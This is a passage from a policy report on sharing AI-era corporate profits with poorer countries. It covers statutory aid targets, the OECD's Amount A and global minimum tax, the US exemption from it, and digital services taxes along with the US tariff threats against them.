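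Both parties cut aid despite the law. Britain reduced aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021 and is now lowering it to 0.3% by 2027, according to *Management of the official development assistance spending target 2021-25* (2026), a review by the British aid watchdog ICAI. In 2021 Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, told Parliament that "it matters that we keep our promises to the world's poorest" (Results UK, 2026). As prime minister in 2025, he announced the cut to 0.3% to pay for defence.

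The law requires ministers to explain a missed target to Parliament, but nobody can enforce the target in court. Doughty (2025), a Foreign Office minister, reported that Britain had missed the target in 2024 and noted that the law allows for departures, for example because of economic circumstances. The government says it will return to 0.7% "when fiscal circumstances allow", in the words of the UK Parliament's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026).

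It is doubtful that the law raised aid even while Britain was complying with it. Britain met the target every year from 2013 to 2020, as DevelopmentAid's *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027* notes, so it had already reached 0.7% two years before the law passed. Three other countries have put the target into law with no better results:

| Country | Legal commitment | What happened |
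|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.7% every year (2015 law) | Met until 2020; 0.3% planned for 2027 |
| Belgium | 0.7% from 2010 (2002 law) | Never reached; aid fell 21.4% in 2025 |
| France | Aim for 0.7% by 2025 (2021 law) | Government postponed the goal to 2030; aid fell 10.9% in 2025 |
| Spain | 0.7% by 2030 (2023 law) | Aid rose 10.7% in 2025 but is still less than half the target |

Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark gave more than 0.7% of gross national income in aid in 2025, and aid rose in all four, according to the OECD. They appear to rely on agreement between political parties and on ordinary budgets, without a law like Britain's. Sweden dropped its 1% goal in 2022 but still gave 0.85% in 2025. Lasting support among the main parties seems to protect aid better than a legal target does.

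All four laws set a goal but left parliament to approve the money each year, so these cases do not show that every law would fail. The US government, by contrast, pays Social Security pensions automatically, and Congress would have to pass a new law to stop them. A transfer abroad could follow the same design, though it would lack the voting recipients who protect Social Security and Alaska's dividend. Levies earmarked for an international fund would also avoid the annual budget.

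Commitments that last several years may also help. In 2025 donors' core contributions to the United Nations fell by 27%, while those to the World Bank rose by 6.4%. Governments make three-year pledges to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, whereas many UN agencies depend on voluntary contributions that donors can easily change. Governments may also prefer the World Bank, where the largest contributors have the most votes.

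If AI made rich countries much richer, aid set as a percentage of national income would grow automatically. Britain is giving up this advantage. From 2027 it will set aid budgets as fixed sums, according to the UK government's *Future international development spending set out in Spring Statement*, and it has said it will not adjust them when national income changes. Suppose national income is £3 trillion and aid is 0.3% of that, or £9 billion. If AI unexpectedly raised national income by a tenth, a percentage target would add £900 million, while a fixed budget would add nothing until the government chose to increase it.

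Suppose also that the United States taxed the example company's residual profit and sent $600 million a year to lower-income countries. If it then cut this payment as sharply as it cut aid in 2025, those countries would receive about $259 million the following year, even if the company's profits had not changed. A law like Britain's would only require the government to explain the cut.

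## The OECD agreement on taxing multinational companies

Aid depends on rich countries choosing each year to pay. A poorer country could avoid this dependence by taxing AI profits itself, but long-standing international rules usually prevent it from taxing a company that serves its residents from abroad. In 2021 most of the world's governments agreed to change those rules for the largest companies and to introduce a 15% minimum tax on multinationals' profits. The rule change never took effect, but the minimum tax now raises billions of dollars a year, mainly for richer countries and tax havens.

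### The compromise of the 1920s

Tax rates rose steeply during and after the First World War, and a company that did business in two countries could owe tax on the same profit in both. In the 1920s the League of Nations asked experts which country had the better claim. Countries whose investors owned businesses abroad wanted the investor's country of residence to tax the income. Countries that received the investment wanted to tax the income where the business earned it. Either principle would clearly have benefited some countries at the expense of others, and governments could not agree on one.

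Instead, they gave the country where a business operates the main right to tax its active profit, and the investor's country the main right to tax passive income, such as interest (Avi-Yonah and Kim, 2025, *The Ancien Régime, 1923–1979*). The reasoning was that a business should pay for the public services that help it earn money. A foreign-owned factory uses local roads, courts and police, while someone who only holds its bonds does not. More than 3,000 treaties between pairs of countries still follow this arrangement.

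Under these treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as a factory or branch. In the 1920s this condition excluded little profit, since a company that sold a lot in a foreign country usually needed premises there. The condition was also practical to enforce, because tax officials could inspect books and seize property at the premises.

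An AI company can sell a lot in a country without having premises there. Suppose people in Ghana pay the example company $50 million a year for subscriptions, and the company runs the service from the United States. Under a standard tax treaty, Ghana could not tax any of the profit. A sales office in Accra would change little, because the company could pay the office a modest fee for marketing and record the remaining profit in the country where it holds the rights to the software.

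### How Amount A would work

The 2021 agreement came from the Inclusive Framework, a body of about 140 countries and territories that negotiates tax rules under the OECD and the G20. By November of that year, 137 of them had joined the OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021). Amount A, one part of the agreement, would let countries where the largest companies have customers tax some of those companies' residual profit, even if the companies had no office there.

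A company would fall under Amount A if its worldwide revenue exceeded €20 billion and its profit exceeded 10% of revenue. Mining, oil and regulated financial companies are exempt. The amount of profit that a market country could tax is

0.25 × (*P* – 0.1*R*) × *S* ÷ *R*,

where *P* is the company's worldwide profit before tax, *R* is its worldwide revenue and *S* is its sales in that country. A country would qualify if the company sold at least €1 million there, or €250,000 if the country's economy was smaller than €40 billion. Other countries would then have to give up tax on the same profit, starting with those where the company records the most profit relative to its payroll and equipment.

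Amount A would reallocate a quarter of the example company's $30 billion residual profit, or $7.5 billion.

| Where the customers are | Share of sales | Taxable profit under Amount A | Tax, if every country charged 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | $3.75 billion | $750 million |
| European Union | 25% | $1.88 billion | $375 million |
| Other richer countries | 15% | $1.13 billion | $225 million |
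| Lower-income countries | 10% | $0.75 billion | $150 million |

Lower-income countries would collect $150 million, a quarter of what they would get by taxing their whole $3 billion share of the residual profit at the same rate. Half of the reallocated profit would go to the United States, which is both the company's home country and its largest market.

This calculation assumes that every country joins and qualifies. It also leaves out an adjustment that reduces a country's share if it already taxes some of the company's residual profit, for example through a local subsidiary. The adjustment would probably affect the United States most and countries where the company has no office least. The net gain would be less than $150 million, because a country that joined would have to abolish any digital services tax.

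If the example company made a loss, the formula would give every country nothing. The loss would also reduce later payments, because companies can carry losses forward. If the company lost $20 billion one year and earned $40 billion the next, only $20 billion would count. Amount A would then reallocate $2.5 billion instead of $7.5 billion, and lower-income countries could tax $250 million of it. The profit test also covers earlier years, so a newly profitable company might not owe anything yet. OpenAI and Anthropic are now large enough for Amount A but would contribute nothing.

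Amount A would reallocate about $16.5 billion of NVIDIA's profit from its latest quarter (25% of its residual profit), or $66 billion over a year at that pace. For comparison, the OECD (2023) estimated that Amount A would have reallocated $204.6 billion of profit from 106 companies in 2021. However, the formula counts a sale in the country where the customer uses the product, and NVIDIA's customers mostly use its chips in data centres in richer countries. If a data centre in Virginia answered questions from people in Ghana, the sale of its chips would probably still count as American. Most of today's AI rent would therefore go to countries with data centres, few of which are poor.

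### Why Amount A stalled

Amount A would override existing tax treaties, so it needs a new one. The OECD published the text in October 2023. According to its overview, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), the treaty will take effect only if at least 30 states ratify it and those states are home to at least 60% of the companies that Amount A would cover. Nearly half of those companies are American, so the treaty cannot take effect without the United States.

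American ratification normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, and Republicans opposed the agreement. The Biden administration considered asking Congress to approve it by simple majority instead. Pat Toomey, a Republican senator, replied, "They don't have any such authority," according to Bloomberg Tax's *Biden Running Out of Options to Meet Global Tax Pact Promises*.

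The cost to the US Treasury would probably have been small. The OECD estimates that about 70% of the reallocated profit would have come from investment hubs such as Luxembourg and Bermuda, where foreign investment is very large compared with the local economy. Its *Economic Impact Assessment of the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) projected only small gains or losses for the few rich countries where the companies are based. The treaty would also have protected American companies from digital services taxes. If senators would not accept this treaty, they would be even less likely to accept one that took a large share of AI profits from the American tax base.

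Developing countries had different objections. In September 2021 the G-24, a group of developing countries that works together on international finance, warned that the agreement would "not be sustainable even in the medium run" unless it gave them a fair share (Connolly 2021, *G-24 warns that global tax deal will fail without better terms*). Amount A would cover only about 100 companies and leave three-quarters of their residual profit under the old rules. In return, a country would have to give up digital services taxes on all companies, including those too small for Amount A, and accept binding decisions by international panels in many disputes.

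Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to join the agreement in October 2021 (RegFollower, 2021). In 2024 the head of an intergovernmental group for developing countries argued that digital services taxes would raise more for its members than Amount A would, which the OECD disputed (Law360, *4 Goals For Gov'ts To Pursue In The UN Tax Convention*, 2024). These objections weakened the case for Amount A but could not have blocked it, because poorer countries are home to very few of the companies involved and the treaty could take effect without those countries.

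Countries missed a 2024 deadline to finish the treaty, although the OECD said they were "still at the table" (International Tax Review's *Amount A deadline passes without agreement*). In May 2026 Kenneth Kies, the US Treasury's senior tax official, called this part of the agreement "dead", according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported in October that members of the Inclusive Framework had since asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy. Many developing countries have turned to negotiations at the United Nations. SAIIA's *Positioning the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) links this shift to the existing system's bias towards countries that export capital.

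More than 130 governments endorsed Amount A in 2021, but none is bound by it. They would have to sign the treaty to reach even formal agreement, the second stage of traction.

### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

Each government could adopt the global minimum tax by passing its own law, without a treaty, so neither the US Senate nor anyone else could stop other countries from adopting it. Countries that joined the 2021 agreement did not have to adopt the tax, but they accepted that others could.

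The minimum tax applies to multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. For each country where it operates, a company divides the tax it pays by the profit it records. If the resulting rate is below 15%, the company owes a top-up tax at a rate equal to the difference. That rate applies to its profit in the country, minus a small return on its payroll and physical assets there.

Suppose the example company records $10 billion of its profit on an island where it pays 5% tax. It has a payroll of $100 million there and $250 million in buildings and equipment. In the first year of the rules it can exclude 10% of the payroll and 8% of the assets, a total of $30 million. The top-up is 10% of the remaining $9.97 billion, or $997 million.

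Hugger, González Cabral and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Minimum Tax and the taxation of MNE profit*, set out who may collect this money, in order:

1. The island can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the island does not, the company's home country can collect it from the parent company.
3. If the home country does not either, other countries where the company operates can collect it. They divide the money according to how many of the company's employees and how much of its physical assets each of them has.

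The last of these, called the undertaxed profits rule, makes it hard for any government to protect its companies by staying out of the agreement. If the island and the home country both refused to collect the $997 million, France, Japan and others could collect it. The company would pay the same amount either way, so the rule gives tax havens like the island a reason to collect the tax themselves.

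The EU adopted the minimum tax in late 2022, and the United Kingdom followed in 2023. By early 2024 about 45 countries and territories were taking steps to introduce it, and Hugger and colleagues expected it to cover around 90% of eligible multinationals by 2025. Ireland, long known for its low company tax, expects €5 billion from the top-up in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect substantial gains. Among poorer countries, Vietnam introduced a domestic top-up tax in 2024, and Kenya has since done the same despite refusing to join the 2021 agreement.

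But the minimum tax does little to share AI rents with the countries where people use AI. The revenue goes to countries where a company records its profit, has its headquarters, or keeps staff and equipment. If the example company had no employees or assets in Ghana, Ghana would get nothing from the $997 million, even if ten million Ghanaians used the company's AI.

The agreement also includes a subject-to-tax rule intended for developing countries. If a subsidiary in Ghana paid $100 million in royalties to an affiliate in a country that taxed them at 2%, Ghana could tax the payment at 7%, which would bring the total to 9% and raise $7 million. The two countries would first have to add the rule to their tax treaty. The rule covers only payments between related companies, so it would not help when Ghanaians paid the American company directly.

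### Who would gain revenue

Hugger and colleagues estimate that the minimum tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year, or 6.5% to 8.1% of all corporate tax revenue. The table compares its effects with those of Amount A. The ranges for the minimum tax reflect different assumptions about how companies would respond, and the estimates apply the payroll and asset exclusions from the first year of the rules.

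| Country group | Minimum tax: gain in corporate tax revenue if Inclusive Framework members with a corporate tax adopt it | Minimum tax: gain if every country adopts it | Amount A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 1.9–3.3% | 3.8–5.3% | Largest percentage gain |
| Lower-middle-income | 3.8–6.0% | 4.2–6.5% | Gain |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.3–5.8% | 5.0–5.6% | Gain |
| High-income | 7.0–8.3% | 6.2–7.8% | Smaller gain for most |
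| Investment hubs | 23.9–34.8% | 30.8–45.3% | Loss |

The minimum tax most helps investment hubs, which would have lost revenue under Amount A. It helps low-income countries least, whereas Amount A would have helped them most in proportion to the corporate tax they already collect. A low-income country that now collects $200 million a year from companies would gain about $4 million to $7 million if Inclusive Framework members adopted the minimum tax.

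In the same estimates, at least four-fifths of low-income countries' modest gain is indirect, coming from companies moving less profit to tax havens once those havens charge 15%. Companies may take years to reorganise, and Hugger and colleagues call the companies' response highly uncertain.

Independent estimates also show the gains concentrated in a few countries. Reitz (2023) finds that 15 countries and territories would receive 82% of the gains if nobody introduced a domestic top-up tax. The EU Tax Observatory's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Tax* (2021) estimates that the United States would gain about €57 billion a year, compared with €4 billion for South Africa and €1.5 billion for Brazil, because most multinationals have their headquarters in rich countries.

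Amount A would have raised much less in total than the minimum tax. The OECD estimates that it would have raised $17.4 billion to $31.7 billion worldwide in 2021, less than the $50 billion fall in aid in 2025. Both sets of estimates use data from before the AI boom, and those for the minimum tax assume that the United States takes part.

### Section 899 and the American exemption

The United States never adopted the minimum tax, although Democrats tried to bring American law into line with it. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he withdrew the country from the agreement and complained that it allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income" (International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*).

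This complaint had some basis, because the undertaxed profits rule could let other countries tax profit that an American company earned at home. If the example company earned $10 billion in the United States and research tax credits reduced its American tax rate to 12%, other countries could charge the missing 3%, or roughly $300 million. Governments had agreed to protect such profit temporarily, but the protection expired at the end of 2025 (EY, *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals*, 2026).

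In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a retaliatory tax, Section 899, aimed at countries with an undertaxed profits rule or a digital services tax. Those countries' residents, companies and governments would have paid an extra 5 percentage points of tax on income from the United States, rising to 20. An investor who owed 30% on American dividends would eventually have owed 50%. Those governments' investment funds would have lost their usual exemption.

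The threat carried risks for the United States too. Wall Street firms warned that the tax could drive foreign investors away. Other governments gave way before it was clear whether Congress would accept those risks. On 28 June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, announced an understanding that would exempt American multinationals from most of the minimum tax. Republicans removed Section 899 from the bill, which became law a few days later.

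The Inclusive Framework, which then had 147 members, adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. From 2026, no country can apply the second and third collection rules to a group with an American parent. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

The American minimum tax on foreign profit is weaker than the global one in that it applies to a company's total foreign profit, while the global tax applies to the profit in each country separately. Suppose a company earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5% and another $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 25%. Its average rate is 15%, so it might owe nothing more under the American tax. Under the global rules, it would owe roughly $1 billion more on its profit in the low-tax country. American companies can therefore still benefit from tax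 havens in ways that German or Japanese competitors cannot.

Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American companies. If the island in the earlier example has one, it can collect the $997 million as before. If it doesn't, France and Japan can no longer collect the money, and the company pays only what it owes under American law.

This matters for poorer countries that compete for investment. Suppose one of them offers the example company a tax holiday on a new data centre. The centre earns $200 million a year, has a payroll of $20 million, and has buildings and equipment worth $1 billion. After first-year exclusions of $82 million, a domestic top-up tax would raise 15% of the remaining $118 million, or $17.7 million. Under the original rules, the country had little reason to give up this money, because another government would otherwise have collected it. Now the company might save some or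 all of it, so it has a reason to ask for the holiday and to build elsewhere if the country refuses. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) call domestic top-up taxes the cornerstone for protecting developing countries' tax revenue, but the American exemption has made it harder for those countries to keep them.

The exemption has also taken time to implement because many governments have to change their own laws. The EU confirmed that the exemption applies within its existing rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). Progress was slower elsewhere. An EY tax specialist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Carve-Out From Global Tax Deal Creates Accounting Headaches* knew of no country that would enact it by the end of March. By June, Kies said of its implementation that "we feel very good about that" (EY, 2026). The United States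 was the only country with this exemption when the Inclusive Framework adopted it.

### Rare success or proof of American power?

Supporters of the minimum tax can point out that it survived, and Goldstein argues in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on* that the effort has not stalled. After four decades of falling company tax rates around the world, governments agreed on a common floor, dozens of them wrote it into law, and even tax havens now charge 15%. Without American ratification, the minimum tax has still moved well ahead of any AI-specific proposal in the fourth stage of traction, collecting money.

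The opposite reading is that the United States joined an agreement, failed to carry it out, threatened the countries that did, and won an exemption. *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve*, a March 2026 opinion article from Bloomberg Government, concludes that neither part of the agreement can count as a success. Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, told the International Bar Association that the January package "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax".

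Milin's description fits the evidence best. Countries can still tax profit that American companies record within their borders, which the 1920s rules already allowed, but they lost the power to tax profit those companies record elsewhere. Amount A would have given market countries a similar power, and the United States prevented that too. This matters for AI because, in the example, lower-income countries' $3 billion share of residual profit would mostly be recorded in the United States or a tax haven, where their domestic top-up taxes cannot reach it.

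The minimum tax is an encouraging precedent in one respect for a coalition that wants to tax AI without American consent. Countries did not have to be generous or trust each other much to join, because each could collect money that would otherwise go to another government. A charge on AI use could have a similar advantage if the user's country kept the revenue. But the minimum tax spread while the American government was either supportive or divided, and the coalition, which included Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, gave way within weeks of the House vote on Section 899. Poorer countries would have less to offer the United States and less ability to retaliate.

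Congress could also renew the threat by bringing back Section 899 in a later budget bill. Republican leaders on tax policy praised the January agreement but said they would watch how other countries carried it out, according to Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation* (2026). The original version of Section 899 also covered digital services taxes, which the January agreement left unresolved.

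## Digital services taxes and American retaliation

A digital services tax (DST) lets a country collect money from foreign technology companies without waiting for the United States to ratify a treaty. More than a dozen countries have introduced one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). France and Britain alone collect close to $2 billion a year. The United States has threatened tariffs over these taxes since 2019. Canada and India dropped theirs under this pressure, while France and Britain have so far kept theirs.

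### A tax on revenue

France charges a 3% tax on the revenue companies earn from online advertising aimed at French users, selling data about them, and running platforms where they deal with one another. The tax applies only to companies that earn at least €750 million a year from these services worldwide and €25 million in France. If an independent seller sells a €100 lamp on Amazon and Amazon keeps a €15 commission, Amazon owes France 45 cents. Film subscriptions and goods that Amazon sells from its own stock are exempt.

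The choice of services reflects the argument that people who write reviews, post photographs and click on adverts help to make a platform profitable, and that their country should therefore have a share of the income. The argument is weaker for a company that sells a finished product online, and most European DSTs leave such sales out.

Governments had several reasons to tax revenue instead of profit. They argue that tax treaties do not prevent a DST because it is not a tax on profit. Revenue is also harder to move to a low-tax country. A company can record its profit in Bermuda, but it cannot easily hide that the people who saw its adverts were in Paris.

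But the same tax rate takes a much larger share of profit from some companies than from others. A 3% tax on all of the example company's EU revenue of $25 billion would come to $750 million, or 7.5% of the $10 billion profit it makes on those sales. For a company with a 5% margin, the tax would take 60% of the profit. A company that was losing money would still have to pay. Britain reduces this problem by offering companies with low margins an alternative calculation, under which a loss-making company pays nothing. This is fairer to struggling companies, but it would also exempt AI developers such as OpenAI while they make losses.

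### Who pays in the end

Amazon raised its commission for French sellers by 3% in October 2019, so a 15% commission became 15.45%. That added 45 cents to the commission on the €100 lamp, equal to the tax. Amazon raised its British fees by 2% the following year, again matching the tax. Google added surcharges to adverts shown in several countries with DSTs, including 2% in Britain and 5% in Austria. The companies that owed the tax tried to collect it from local businesses, which could then raise their own prices.

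A 2019 study by the French tax firm Taj, commissioned by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, predicted that the technology companies would bear only about 5% of the cost of the French tax. Economic theory suggests that a company with a lot of market power should bear much more.

Suppose an AI company spends $20 a month on computing for each subscriber, and a town has 100 minus *P* subscribers when the monthly price is *P* dollars. The company's most profitable price is $60. With a 3% tax on revenue, it keeps 97 cents of each dollar, so it sets its price as if there were no tax and each subscriber cost 20 ÷ 0.97, or $20.62. Its most profitable price rises to $60.31. The tax is $1.81 per subscriber, but the customer pays only 31 cents more, because a larger increase would drive away enough subscribers to reduce the company's profit. If competition had instead driven the price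 down to the $20 cost, the price would have to rise by the full 62 cents of tax.

This calculation is hard to reconcile with what Amazon and Google did. They may have wanted sellers and advertisers to see the tax and complain about it. The listed fee can also overstate the real price increase. Google sells most of its adverts by auction, and an advertiser with a fixed budget facing a 2% surcharge will bid a little less, so Google loses some of what the surcharge brings in. The announced fees show that DSTs cost local businesses something, but not that Amazon and Google escaped the tax.

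### France and the truce of 2021

In 2018 the European Commission proposed a digital services tax for the whole EU. Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland objected, and France passed its own law in July 2019. The French government expected about 30 companies to pay, most of them American.

The United States responded under Section 301 of its trade law, which allows tariffs on countries whose policies the government finds unfair to American business. In December 2019 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that the French tax discriminated against American companies. It proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, cheese and handbags. France postponed collection during 2020 while talks continued. The United States chose a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of cosmetics, soap and handbags, but suspended it before anyone had to pay. France had resumed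 collecting its tax by then.

Other countries had followed France, and in June 2020 USTR opened investigations into DSTs that ten trading partners had adopted or were considering (Fortnam, 2020, *USTR announces new investigations into digital services taxes*). A year later it announced 25% tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and suspended these too. If trade had stayed the same, the tariffs would have cost importers about $520 million a year.

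The October 2021 agreement on Amount A allowed the two sides to reach a truce. The United States dropped the tariffs, and the countries could keep their DSTs until Amount A replaced them. The countries also promised that any company that paid more in DST than it would have owed under Amount A could deduct the difference from its future Amount A taxes. For example, a company that paid France €10 million when it would have owed €6 million under Amount A would receive a €4 million credit. Because Amount A never took effect, no company could use the credit. The European countries collected their taxes throughout the truce, which expired in June 2024.

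ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank that wants a broader Section 301 case against digital rules abroad, complains, fairly, that the United States suspended its retaliation to allow tax negotiations "that have yet to produce results". The truce postponed the dispute and gave the taxes more time to become a regular source of government revenue. Britain's 2% tax raised about £360 million in its first year, roughly nine-tenths of it from five corporate groups, and now raises about £800 million. French revenue grew from about €280 million for 2019 to around €750 million for 2024.

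### India and Canada give way

India had two taxes, which it called equalisation levies. The first, from 2016, took 6% of payments to foreign companies for online advertising. The second, from 2020, took 2% of a much wider range of online sales by foreign companies, including services they sold directly to Indian customers. India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024 and the 6% levy in April 2025, while it was negotiating with the Trump administration over trade. Even so, by the end of August 2025 the United States was charging a 50% tariff on many Indian goods, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

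Canada gave way more suddenly. Its 3% tax became law in June 2024 but applied to revenue from 2022 on, so companies' first payments would cover three years. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax. The talks resumed, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

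Britain discussed its DST with the United States in the same period and kept it. The trade deal the two countries announced in May 2025 left the tax unchanged and set a 10% tariff on most British goods, much lower than the rates Canada and India later faced.

### The 100% threat and the law behind it

On 15 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax. The threat came just before a G7 summit, and he had already demanded repeal several times (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). Eleven days later he extended the threat to any country that introduced such a tax, promising a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). The tariff would override existing trade deals and begin immediately "if they proceed". The wording suggests he meant European countries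 planning new taxes more than those that had collected one for years.

It is not clear that he could impose such a tariff immediately. Most of the tariffs that Trump announced in 2025 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which a president can act within days. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The president's remaining powers are slower or more limited:

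| Power | What it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Tariff of up to 15% | Ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it; meant for balance-of-payments problems |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Tariffs with no fixed maximum | USTR must investigate, consult the other government and make a finding |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Tariffs of up to 50% | The president must find discrimination against American commerce; apparently never used |
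| Section 891 of the US tax code | Double the American tax on a country's citizens and companies | The president must find that its taxes are discriminatory or extraterritorial; apparently never used |

Only Section 301 would allow a 100% tariff. It requires an investigation, which delays tariffs, but not for very long. Within hours of the ruling, Trump imposed a 10% tariff on nearly all countries under Section 122. By the time it expired on 24 July, USTR had completed Section 301 cases against 60 economies and replaced it with tariffs of 10% to 12.5%. The official reason was that these economies did too little to stop trade in goods made with forced labour (China Daily's *US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026)). In a separate case, USTR (2026) found in November that 14 economies had unfair excess capacity in manufacturing.

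A case against DSTs could move at least as fast, because USTR already reached findings on seven countries between 2019 and 2021. JD Supra's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners* reports that the agency listed DSTs among the subjects it planned to investigate on an "accelerated timeframe". *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reports that in April the agency's head, Jamieson Greer, said he had possible actions on digital trade barriers "in draft" and would use them if negotiations failed.

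Trump also announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU in July, the day after the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its competition rules. In *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, Superville and Binkley (2026) quote him predicting "a substantial TARIFF" at the earliest possible moment. The investigation concerns fines, but a tariff on European goods would put pressure on the EU whatever the tariff's legal basis.

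In seven years of threats, the United States does not appear to have collected any tariff imposed specifically because of a digital services tax. Its successes have come from threats and from negotiations in which much more than the tax was at stake.

### Why some governments kept their taxes

Dependence on the American market is the most obvious explanation for which countries gave way. The table ranks countries by the approximate share of their goods exports that went to the United States in 2024.

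| Country | Exports to the US | Tax | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 76% | 3% | Withdrawn before the first payment |
| India | 18% | 6% on advertising, 2% on other online sales | Abolished in 2024 and 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 16% | 2% | Kept |
| Italy | 10% | 3% | Kept |
| France | 8% | 3% | Kept |
| Austria | 8% | 5%, advertising only | Kept |
| Turkey | 6% | 7.5% | Kept, but cut to 5% in 2026 |
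| Spain | 5% | 3% | Kept |

Canada and India, the two countries that repealed their taxes, rank highest in dependence on exports to the United States. That dependence is a convincing explanation for Canada, since no government could risk three-quarters of its exports for a tax worth about C$1.4 billion a year. It explains India's repeal less well, because India was barely more dependent than Britain, which has an economy of about the same size and kept its tax. Economic size alone explains even less, since Austria kept its tax with an economy less than a quarter the size of Canada's.

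EU membership probably helped protect Austria, France, Italy and Spain from American retaliation. The EU negotiates trade as a bloc and can retaliate as one, so a tariff on Austrian goods could lead to a European tariff on American goods. This protection is incomplete because the United States can target products that come mostly from one country, as it did with champagne. Britain had no such protection in 2025, but the United States had no large goods trade deficit with Britain to complain about.

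Timing also seems to have mattered. A government that drops a tax it already collects has to replace the revenue, which in Britain would be £800 million a year. Canada had included the revenue in its forecasts but had not received it, and the backdated first bill gave American companies an urgent reason to ask for help. The European taxes also survived their first confrontation in 2021, when the American government wanted those countries' support for Amount A. Canada and India negotiated in 2025 with an administration that had rejected Amount A and was using emergency tariffs against nearly every country.

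Eight countries are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since the most dependent country also had the newest tax. But the cases cast doubt on the idea that repealing a DST leads to lower tariffs. Under the Section 301 tariffs of July 2026, Britain, which kept its DST, faces the same 10% rate as Canada and India, which dropped theirs. Canada and India might have been treated worse if they had refused, and the United States sets its tariffs for many reasons, but a finance minister looking at the record would see no clear reward for repeal.

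### The European Union's 3% levy

On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed reviving the digital services tax for the whole EU to raise money for the budget that begins in 2028. His proposal replaced the Commission's suggested annual charge on large companies of all kinds, which Germany and others had opposed.

Under the proposed EU tax, companies would pay 3% of their net revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation and user data. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts* reports that it would cover companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU. Costa said the levy was not directed against any company or country. In practice, it would apply to Google, Meta and Amazon, and the thresholds would exempt most of their smaller European competitors.

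All 27 member states must agree to a new EU tax. According to Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support the idea and Germany is open to it, while Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. Support is wider than it was in 2019, since Denmark was one of the countries that objected to the earlier proposal and Germany had also held back in the past, partly for fear of American tariffs.

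Ireland is the most determined opponent of the EU digital levy. Google, Meta and other American companies run their European business from there and pay a large part of the country's corporate tax. Its prime minister, Micheál Martin, opposed the levy in Brussels (The Irish Times' *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland* (2026)). Thomas Byrne, the minister for EU affairs, said that damaging companies' ability to compete and employ people "becomes self-defeating" (Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026)). The other governments cannot outvote Ireland, but they could offer it something else in the budget in return for its vote.

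Nine or more EU countries could ask to adopt a tax among themselves. Eleven tried this with a tax on financial transactions in 2013 and have still not introduced it. Agreement on a digital services tax might be easier because several countries already have one, but a tax in only some countries would be an awkward way to fund the whole EU.

The US State Department said that Washington rejected any EU-wide digital services tax. Some European politicians think the threat of retaliation has weakened since Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026) quotes Siegfried Mureșan, who negotiates the budget for the European Parliament, as saying that trade threats had become less likely. This may be too optimistic, because a president needs no vote in Congress to impose a tariff under Section 301, and Democrats have also defended American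 technology companies against foreign taxes. The Biden administration announced the 2021 tariffs and formally challenged Canada's tax in 2024.

Companies are using the same threat in their lobbying. In *Digital Services Tax*, a statement for CCIA, Peters (2026) urged leaders to reject the levy. Eleven trade associations warned that the levy could provoke "aggressive retaliation".

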